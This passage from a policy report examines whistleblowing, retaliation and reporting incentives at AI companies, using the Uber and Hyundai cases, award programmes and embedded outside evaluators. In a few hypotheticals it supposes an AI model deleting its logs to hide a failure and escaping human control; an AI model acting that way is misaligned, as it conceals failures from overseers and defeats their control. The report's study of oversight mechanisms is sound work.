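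The study is good evidence that heavy use of a hotline is not a bad sign. It is weaker evidence that reports prevent harm, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. The study also measured hotline use rather than fear. It covered all kinds of corporate misconduct, and lawsuits over harassment or accounting have little in common with a model that deletes its logs.

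EQS surveyed more than 1,200 companies about misconduct that cost them money. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the web page of a campaign for open whistleblowing policies, reports that a third of the affected companies uncovered over 80 per cent of the damage through whistleblowing channels. But EQS sells such channels, and the figure excludes any damage the companies never found.

The immigration study by Amanda Grittner and Matthew Johnson is more relevant because it examined a rise in fear, during which safety complaints fell while injuries rose. Neither it nor the hotline study covered AI companies in particular. Applying their results to alignment failures is a reasonable inference, since AI companies also rely on employees to give managers unwelcome news.

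Fear of retaliation could hide fewer problems at AI companies than in meat packing, because AI companies pay safety researchers to find failures, and a well-known researcher can get another job more easily than a meat packer. It could also hide more, because only one person may know about a rare failure in a log, whereas an injury is obvious to everyone in the building.

### The warning at Uber

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed several executives and lawyers. He wrote that Uber's test cars were routinely in accidents and that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He thought the company had not properly vetted or trained some of its safety operators, and he recommended a smaller fleet and a return to two operators in each car. The news site The Information published the email that December.

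Five days after Miller sent it, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car's only operator had been looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms.

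The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, all of which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture". The self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. In the autumn of 2017, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

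Miller's warning therefore matched much of what the investigators later found. A second operator might well have been watching the road. But Miller did not predict that the software would misread a pedestrian, and his accident figures call for some caution. The NTSB counted 37 crashes in self-driving mode over 18 months, and in most of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. Miller may also have been counting minor damage and accidents under manual control.

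The case offers little evidence about the effects of fear, though it is often cited as a lesson about whistleblowers. Miller sent his warning to people with the power to ground the cars. It failed at the fourth step, where managers have to act. Five days was too little time to retrain the operators but enough to suspend testing. Fear may have mattered earlier, among the engineers who knew about the braking delay, but the public record does not show whether any of them objected to it.

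### What AI staff say about reporting

AIWI's survey of staff at six leading AI companies should eventually provide better evidence, but no results were public by December 2026. The survey takes 5 minutes, with an optional 10-minute extension. AIWI tries to exclude outsiders by recruiting through selected channels and asking questions that only an insider could easily answer.

The survey page promises "no metadata collection" but also says that AIWI will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data. An employee who fears retaliation could still notice the conflict and close the page, and the survey would then miss the people whose answers matter most.

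AIWI's earlier interviews suggest that many insiders do not know or understand their company's reporting system. One said of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". At least one former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if an employee took a training course on whistleblowing. If so, an employee could reveal her intentions just by trying to find out how to report. The interviews can show that such worries exist but not how common they are, because the campaign page does not give the number of interviews.

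Some AI staff have been more willing to talk to outsiders. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government in which workers at leading AI companies expressed significant concerns about safety. They may have raised these concerns with their managers too.

### What the companies promise

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored the whistleblowing policies of nine AI companies from 0 to 10, using 29 criteria. It relied on public documents and companies' survey responses, some from 2025. The table covers five of the nine companies.

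| Company | Is the policy public? | Whom it protects | Does a loss-of-control concern count? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework | Staff, board members and apparently research partners | Yes, according to its survey answers | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's code of conduct | Current and former staff, contractors, partners, suppliers | Yes, according to its survey answers | 5.6 |
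| OpenAI | Yes | Staff, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Yes, as an "AI Safety Concern" | 5.4 |
| Meta | Only a summary | Current and former staff, contractors, partners, suppliers | Yes, according to its survey answers | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | Current staff, as of July 2025 | Not in its latest answers | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The Future of Life Institute gave no points where it had no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than a bad policy. Small differences among the top scores also mean little. For example, OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes a hotline that lets the company reply to anonymous reporters.

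Meta's score is an even poorer guide to how the company treats critics. Transformer reported that Meta enforced an arbitration clause barring Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical book about the company.

xAI's answers have changed in both directions. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that its policy covered loss-of-control concerns, but that staff could not report anonymously and that management had to approve any investigation. Devin Kim lost his job there two months later. In late 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it now allowed anonymous reports and independent investigations, but it listed only violations of law as covered. If the later answer is complete, an xAI engineer who saw a model escape human control, without breaking any law, would have gained a channel but lost the right to use it.

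OpenAI has the most detailed public policy on raising concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the old one. AIWI praised the policy's deadlines, under which OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally provides an update within 30 days.

But these deadlines appear only in the section on misconduct, such as fraud or harassment. For an AI safety concern, OpenAI promises to say when its review has ended but sets no deadline. The policy describes this review as a check on whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, not as a formal investigation. The engineer with the three odd runs could therefore learn that the right executive had considered her report and decided to launch anyway.

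OpenAI can reasonably argue that safety concerns are often matters of judgment and that a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule the researchers. The officer can also pass a concern to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. But the Future of Life Institute notes that the company's leaders can override the advisory group, and AIWI found no right of appeal for an employee who disagrees with the outcome.

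The policy forbids retaliation, including isolation and other subtle forms, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Any employer would want this exception. However, employers in many of these disputes explain their actions in the same way, so an anxious engineer may not find the promise very reassuring. AIWI adds that the policy does not establish whether she could enforce it in court beyond the protection the law already gives her.

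### The campaign for publication

OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025, AIWI and more than 35 signatories began the Publish Your Policies campaign, which asked companies to publish their policies first and then their results, such as the number of reports, how the company resolved them and how many of the people who made them later left.

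This campaign drew the cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, declined to name the sender because he was still trying to work with the company. He told Transformer that AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch. The company may have objected to outsiders contacting its staff, and its legal argument is hard to judge without the letter. But the campaign was asking for a kind of document that OpenAI had already published without obvious harm.

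Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy on breaches of its safety framework in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits the company with being the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is slightly generous, because California's SB 53 was about to require an anonymous reporting channel, though not a published policy. In early 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

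In its ratings, AIWI credits none of the six companies it tracks with publishing results from their whistleblowing systems. Anthropic has come closest, by sharing with METR some information about how its system is used. In a 2024 study of about 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases, so AI companies could presumably do so too.

If a company receives two reports in a year, it may have few problems, or its staff may be afraid to report them. When Amy Edmondson compared hospital units in the 1990s, those with more open leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit them. A company that published only its number of reports could therefore look worse as its staff became less afraid.

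### Do automated tests and outside evaluators make staff reports less important?

Fear of retaliation doesn't affect an automated test, which can also check every version of a model and scan far more logs than any team of people. Suppose a test has a 60 per cent chance of catching the failure that the five engineers saw, whether or not any of them reports it, and that its result goes straight to someone who will act on it. The chance that the company learns of the failure is then 93 per cent with calm engineers and 76 per cent with frightened ones. Fear lowers the chance by 17 percentage points with the test, compared with 42 without it.

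This is a strong argument for testing, but it depends on who is alerted. If only the same five engineers are, they learn nothing new, and one of them still has to report the problem. People also choose what to test for and how bad a result must be to delay a launch. A frightened engineer may accept a threshold that she thinks is too lenient, and a model that worries her will then pass the test.

Outside evaluators do not depend on the company for their jobs, and they can publish some of what they find, but their access is limited. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the deepest access it had given testers before release was to a version of the model without safety training or filters, along with the model's written reasoning where testers needed it. Two companies chose "more than two weeks" as the longest continuous access they had given any evaluator, though they could have chosen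 three or five weeks.

OpenAI also requires evaluators to get its approval before they publish pre-release findings, and it decides what goes into its own published reports. In one case, METR wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because a longer assessment was already under way. Some evaluators now work inside the companies, which should let them see more.

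Evaluators still need employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who says he was its technical contact for METR's investigation. Whatever the company's reasons, the next employee in that role may answer METR's questions more cautiously, and METR could not easily tell what that employee had left out.

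## Which measures lead to more reports and less retaliation?

Cash awards have the best evidence of increasing reports. There is good evidence that legal protection from dismissal makes workplaces safer, but it comes from only one study. No measure has strong evidence of reducing retaliation, and almost none of the research comes from AI companies.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
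| 1 | Cash awards | Comparisons of real fraud cases, and experiments | They pay only if a company is penalised for breaking a law |
| 2 | Legal protection from dismissal | A study of injuries across US states | It did not count reports |
| 3 | Anonymous channels | Disclosures that companies acted on | No comparison with named reports |
| 4= | Legal funds and expert advice | No published results | Unknown how many people they help |
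| 4= | Fines and prison for retaliation | Nothing direct | Cases may be too rare to deter anyone |
| 4= | Evaluators inside the company | No results yet | The law may not protect staff who talk to them |

A low rank means that nobody has tested the measure well. It may still work.

### The vehicle safety award

In December 2015, Congress created an award for people in the car industry who report defects. *Senate Report 114-13* says the aim is to get these reports "as early as possible". An employee or contractor of a vehicle manufacturer, part supplier or dealership can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money the government collects if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

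The U.S. Code's *Whistleblower incentives and protections* requires that a worker's information be new to the government and concern a problem likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. If the company has an internal channel that protects staff from retaliation, the worker must try it first, unless she reasonably believes that this would lead to retaliation or that the company already knows about the problem.

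If the van engineer reports the late braking to NHTSA and the agency collects $4 million from her company for hiding the defect, she could receive between $400,000 and $1.2 million. If the company recalled the vans promptly and paid no penalty, she would get nothing, even if her warning saved lives.

### Kim Gwang-ho and Hyundai

Kim Gwang-ho joined Hyundai in 1991 and moved in 2015 to the team that decides on recalls. That year Hyundai recalled about half a million Sonatas in the United States, blaming a manufacturing flaw that could stall the engine. According to the Taipei Times (2017), Kim said an internal report showed that the engine's design was also at fault and that more models were affected. Hyundai rejected his claims and said it had been monitoring the issues all along.

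According to The Truth About Cars' *Company Whistleblower Behind Latest Recall of 240,000 Hyundai, Kia Vehicles* (2017), Kim first took the problem to Hyundai's auditors, who apparently did nothing. In August 2016 he flew to Washington and gave NHTSA 250 pages of documents about the engine problem and nine other faults. He also went to South Korean regulators and journalists, and posted documents online.

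Hyundai dismissed him that November and sued him. He returned to work in April 2017 after the South Korean commission ordered his reinstatement, but resigned about a month later. Hyundai then agreed to end its legal action.

Regulators largely supported his account. In May 2017 the South Korean government ordered Hyundai and its affiliate Kia to recall 240,000 vehicles over defects he had reported. It was the companies' first compulsory recall there, according to Fortune's *Hyundai and Kia Will Recall 240,000 Vehicles After Whistleblower Complaint* (2017). NHTSA opened two investigations the same month and concluded that the companies had recalled more than 1.6 million US vehicles too late and given the agency inaccurate information. In 2020 the companies agreed to penalties of $210 million.

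Claims Journal (2021) reported that NHTSA gave Kim more than $24 million, its first award to a whistleblower. NHTSA's *Whistleblower Award Determination*, which does not name him, bases the award on the $81 million in cash that the companies had paid out of the $210 million. The award was 30 per cent of that cash, or $24.3 million. Kim had asked for $41.1 million, counting another $56 million that the companies had agreed to spend on testing and data systems. NHTSA refused to count it because the law allows awards only from money the government has collected.

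Unusually, Kim has said openly that the money mattered. He learned about the US law in training that Hyundai provided. He told Reuters that the award he expected "outweighed the sacrifice I had to make", according to NDTV's *Hyundai Whistleblower, $24 Million In Hand, Plans To Help Others Speak Up* (2021). But he said this after winning the award. In 2017 he had said that the problems would stay buried if he kept quiet, so he may have had both motives.

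The prospect of an award did not stop Hyundai from dismissing him, and he waited more than five years for the money. Other engineers can't count on an award. In March 2026, NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* page still listed his as the only one, and NHTSA can refuse to pay someone who qualifies, according to Whistleblower Network News. Still, the programme paid an engineer in Seoul, whom American protection from retaliation would probably not have helped.

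### The SEC's awards

The SEC runs a much larger programme for violations of investment law, with the same award range of 10 to 30 per cent. The totals for 2023 to 2025 come from Whistleblower Network News. The 2026 figures come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, which Smoak (2026) wrote for a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People who received an award |
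|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 |

The totals vary so much partly because a few awards are very large. Two people shared about $98 million in 2024, according to the SEC. The programme has awarded roughly $2.4 billion since 2011.

Most applicants for SEC whistleblower awards get nothing. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records final refusals to 275 people; about 15 per cent of those who received a final decision that year got an award. Future awards also depend on how many cases the agency brings. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026 and the money ordered fell to about $1.1 billion.

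### Do awards cause more reports?

The SEC's figures cannot show whether awards increase reporting, because some of the people who reported would have done so without the chance of an award. A better test is to compare how often similar workers report with and without that chance.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care companies bill the government for much of their work, and the False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government receive a share of the money it recovers. The gap is large, though health care differs from other industries in other ways.

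Experiments can isolate the effect of money on reporting. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo had volunteers play employees who could report a manager's fraud, and rewards made them significantly more likely to do so. But the sums were small, and the volunteers weren't risking their careers or visas.

These results mostly concern fraud. An accountant who finds a false invoice usually knows it is illegal, but an engineer who sees three odd runs in a log may not know whether anything is wrong. Although an award might persuade her to investigate further, it can't resolve that uncertainty.

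### False reports and moral motives

Awards could attract false or worthless reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The agency barred five people from the programme for frivolous award claims. Worthless tips take up investigators' time but rarely earn money, because an award requires a successful case. Someone who knowingly lies to NHTSA loses any award and can face prosecution.

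A more serious danger is that a worker might wait to report a violation until it grows, since a bigger penalty means a bigger award. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal 2025. The vehicle law does not list delay as a factor, though it lets NHTSA consider anything relevant. NHTSA should treat delay in reporting a brake defect at least as severely as the SEC treats delay.

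Critics also worry that payment displaces moral motives. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel surveyed more than 2,000 employees for *The Incentives Matrix* (2010) and found that offering money sometimes made people less willing to report. Butler and colleagues did not find that payment substantially displaced the wish for social approval. The two results are compatible, because a payment might put off someone who already feels a duty to report but persuade someone who is undecided.

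Evidence from real whistleblowers is fairly reassuring. Beri and Baker found apparent moral motives in at least 87 per cent of their cases and financial ones in 27 per cent, although awards were rarely available. They also cite a study of drug industry whistleblowers who stood to receive 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered but gave integrity, justice and altruism as their top three motives. People have an obvious reason to describe their motives this way, but a worker can want both to stop a hazard and to keep paying the mortgage.

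### Could awards work for AI?

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. Under current AI law, this payment would often be little or nothing. California's SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation could never exceed the $1 million threshold that the vehicle and SEC programmes use. Even without a threshold, 30 per cent of the maximum penalty would be $300,000, a quarter of the $1.2 million in vested shares that the safety researcher would be risking.

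A percentage award also pays nothing for reporting a danger when no law was broken, because there is no penalty to share. Congress could offer a fixed payment instead, but someone would have to judge how valuable each warning was. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting a whistleblower's shares vest early. This suits staff at AI companies better, since much of what they stand to lose is equity.

### Legal protection from dismissal

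The best evidence for legal protection comes from ordinary workplaces. Over several decades, courts in many US states began to recognise an exception to at-will employment for dismissals that violate public policy. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Matthew Johnson, Daniel Schwab and Patrick Koval compared states before and after this change and found that injuries fell.

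This evidence is more relevant to safety engineers than the research on fraud because it measures harm to people. It does not show how the protection worked. Workers may have reported more hazards, or employers may have fixed more of them in case somebody complained. It also does not show which provisions matter, such as a 90-day presumption of retaliation or double back pay. A worker can benefit only if she knows the law exists.

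### Anonymous channels

Keeping a whistleblower's identity secret makes it harder for an employer to retaliate. The vehicle law generally forbids NHTSA to reveal information that could identify a whistleblower, with exceptions such as when a company is entitled to the information in a public proceeding. In South Korea, revealing a whistleblower's identity is punishable by up to five years in prison, according to the lawyers Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Anti-Corruption 2025*.

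Anonymous reports can lead to change. AIWI recounts that after an anonymous employee disclosed Meta's policy on chatbots and children, the company confirmed the document was authentic and revised the policy. In that case, the document was the evidence. A report about three odd test runs is harder to make anonymously, because investigators need to ask which model was tested and how to repeat the test. The reporting channel therefore has to let investigators question the reporter without learning who she is.

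Anonymity protects people least in small teams. Suppose six engineers know about a flaw, one has already raised it in a meeting, and a regulator then receives an anonymous report. If the manager thinks she is ten times as likely to have sent it as each of the other five, he will put the chance it was her at 10 in 15, or 67 per cent. If 200 people had known about the flaw, the same reasoning would give about 5 per cent.

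An engineer who follows the usual advice and tells her manager first gives up much of her anonymity. She could wait until more people know about the flaw, but the delay may be dangerous. She could also leave out details that only her team has, but that would weaken the report.

Staying anonymous can weaken an engineer's later retaliation lawsuit, because it is harder to show that the company knew she made the report. It would help her to give a lawyer a dated copy of the report and to keep any message in which a manager guesses that she made it.

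### Legal funds and expert advice

AIWI is one of several services that try to help workers before they report. Gitau and colleagues, one of whom founded AIWI, say its Contact Hub connects AI company staff with specialised lawyers and other support, often free of charge. They say the group also offers grants for whistleblowers' legal defence and guidance on digital privacy.

A defence grant helps a worker pay her legal fees while a dispute is under way, which retaliation laws mostly don't do. If she wins, she may recover those fees, but only years later, and a dispute over her shares could cost $150,000 in the meantime. A grant could let her start the case, and it would make the company's threats less frightening even if she never needed the money.

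AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously question independent experts, whom the insider and AIWI choose together. The engineer who found that a model had deleted its logs could ask whether a clean-up script would normally cause this. If the expert thought so, the engineer could check the script before accusing anyone of hiding a failure. If not, she could write a more specific report.

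The service asks insiders not to reveal confidential information, but a question without any details may get a useless answer. A company could also treat a detailed question to a technical expert as a leak, whereas conversations with a lawyer about legal advice are normally privileged. An engineer in doubt should see a lawyer first and agree on what she can ask the expert.

These services look worthwhile because they are cheap and hard to misuse. But no published study shows whether people who use them report more often, make better reports or suffer less retaliation.

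### Fines and prison

Gitau and colleagues want the federal AI bill to punish retaliation directly. Their proposed company fine of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue would also apply to retaliation, and the Labor Department could fine individuals up to $10,000. Anyone who retaliated knowingly, wilfully and with intent could also go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years in aggravated cases.

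A company that spends $6 billion a year on share-based pay would probably barely notice a $600,000 award to a worker. But a fine of any size deters retaliation only if managers expect someone to impose it. If a company faced a maximum fine of $100 million and the chance of a finding against it were 1 per cent, close to the share of complaints OSHA upholds, the expected fine would be $1 million. Raising the chance to 5 per cent would increase the expected fine to $5 million without changing the maximum.

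Research on ordinary crime generally finds that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. If the same applies to retaliation, Congress might deter more of it by hiring investigators than by raising the maximum fine. It could also do both and use the fines to pay for the investigators.

A manager might fear prison more than a fine that the company pays. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions and rely on the threat of prison to deter retaliation, but they give no data on whether it works. California already makes retaliation against whistleblowers a misdemeanour, yet Robert Gruendel and Devin Kim say that companies there dismissed them for safety warnings. South Korean law also allowed prison sentences for retaliation when Hyundai dismissed Kim Gwang-ho. These cases show that the threat does not always work, but nobody can count the dismissals it has prevented.

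The draft also defines aggravated cases too broadly. They include any retaliation against someone who disclosed a substantial and specific danger, which is the main kind of report the bill was written to protect, so the five-year maximum would apply to many ordinary cases. Prosecutors would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, so a supervisor who sincerely thought the engineer was a poor performer would probably not be convicted, even if the engineer won her civil case against the company.

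### Evaluators inside the company

A company can let outsiders look for problems instead of waiting for employees to report them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

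Evaluators with this access may find a failure in the logs themselves, so that no employee has to report it. An employee could also point the evaluators to a particular test without sending anything outside the company. This might avoid the kind of dispute in which OpenAI dismissed three researchers over information they had shared. But the company may be able to remove confidential evidence from the published report, so readers might see a conclusion without the facts behind it.

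An employee who speaks to these evaluators has little legal protection, because neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal bill covers reports to private groups. A company could tell its staff to cooperate and still accuse an employee of saying too much. An employee with a serious concern would therefore be better protected by also reporting it to someone the law designates, such as a manager or the state attorney general.

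Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. METR's staff resemble these examiners more in their access than in their powers. US bank examiners work for the government, and federal law protects bank employees who tell a banking regulator about a possible violation. METR is a private group whose access depends on an agreement with the company.

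Even government examiners can come under pressure. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, alleged in 2013 that the New York Fed fired her for refusing to change a finding about Goldman. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

AI companies could give their staff more protection without waiting for Congress. They could promise in employment contracts not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's questions honestly, and let evaluators publicly report any breach. An employee could then try to enforce the promise in court, even if no whistleblower law covered her.
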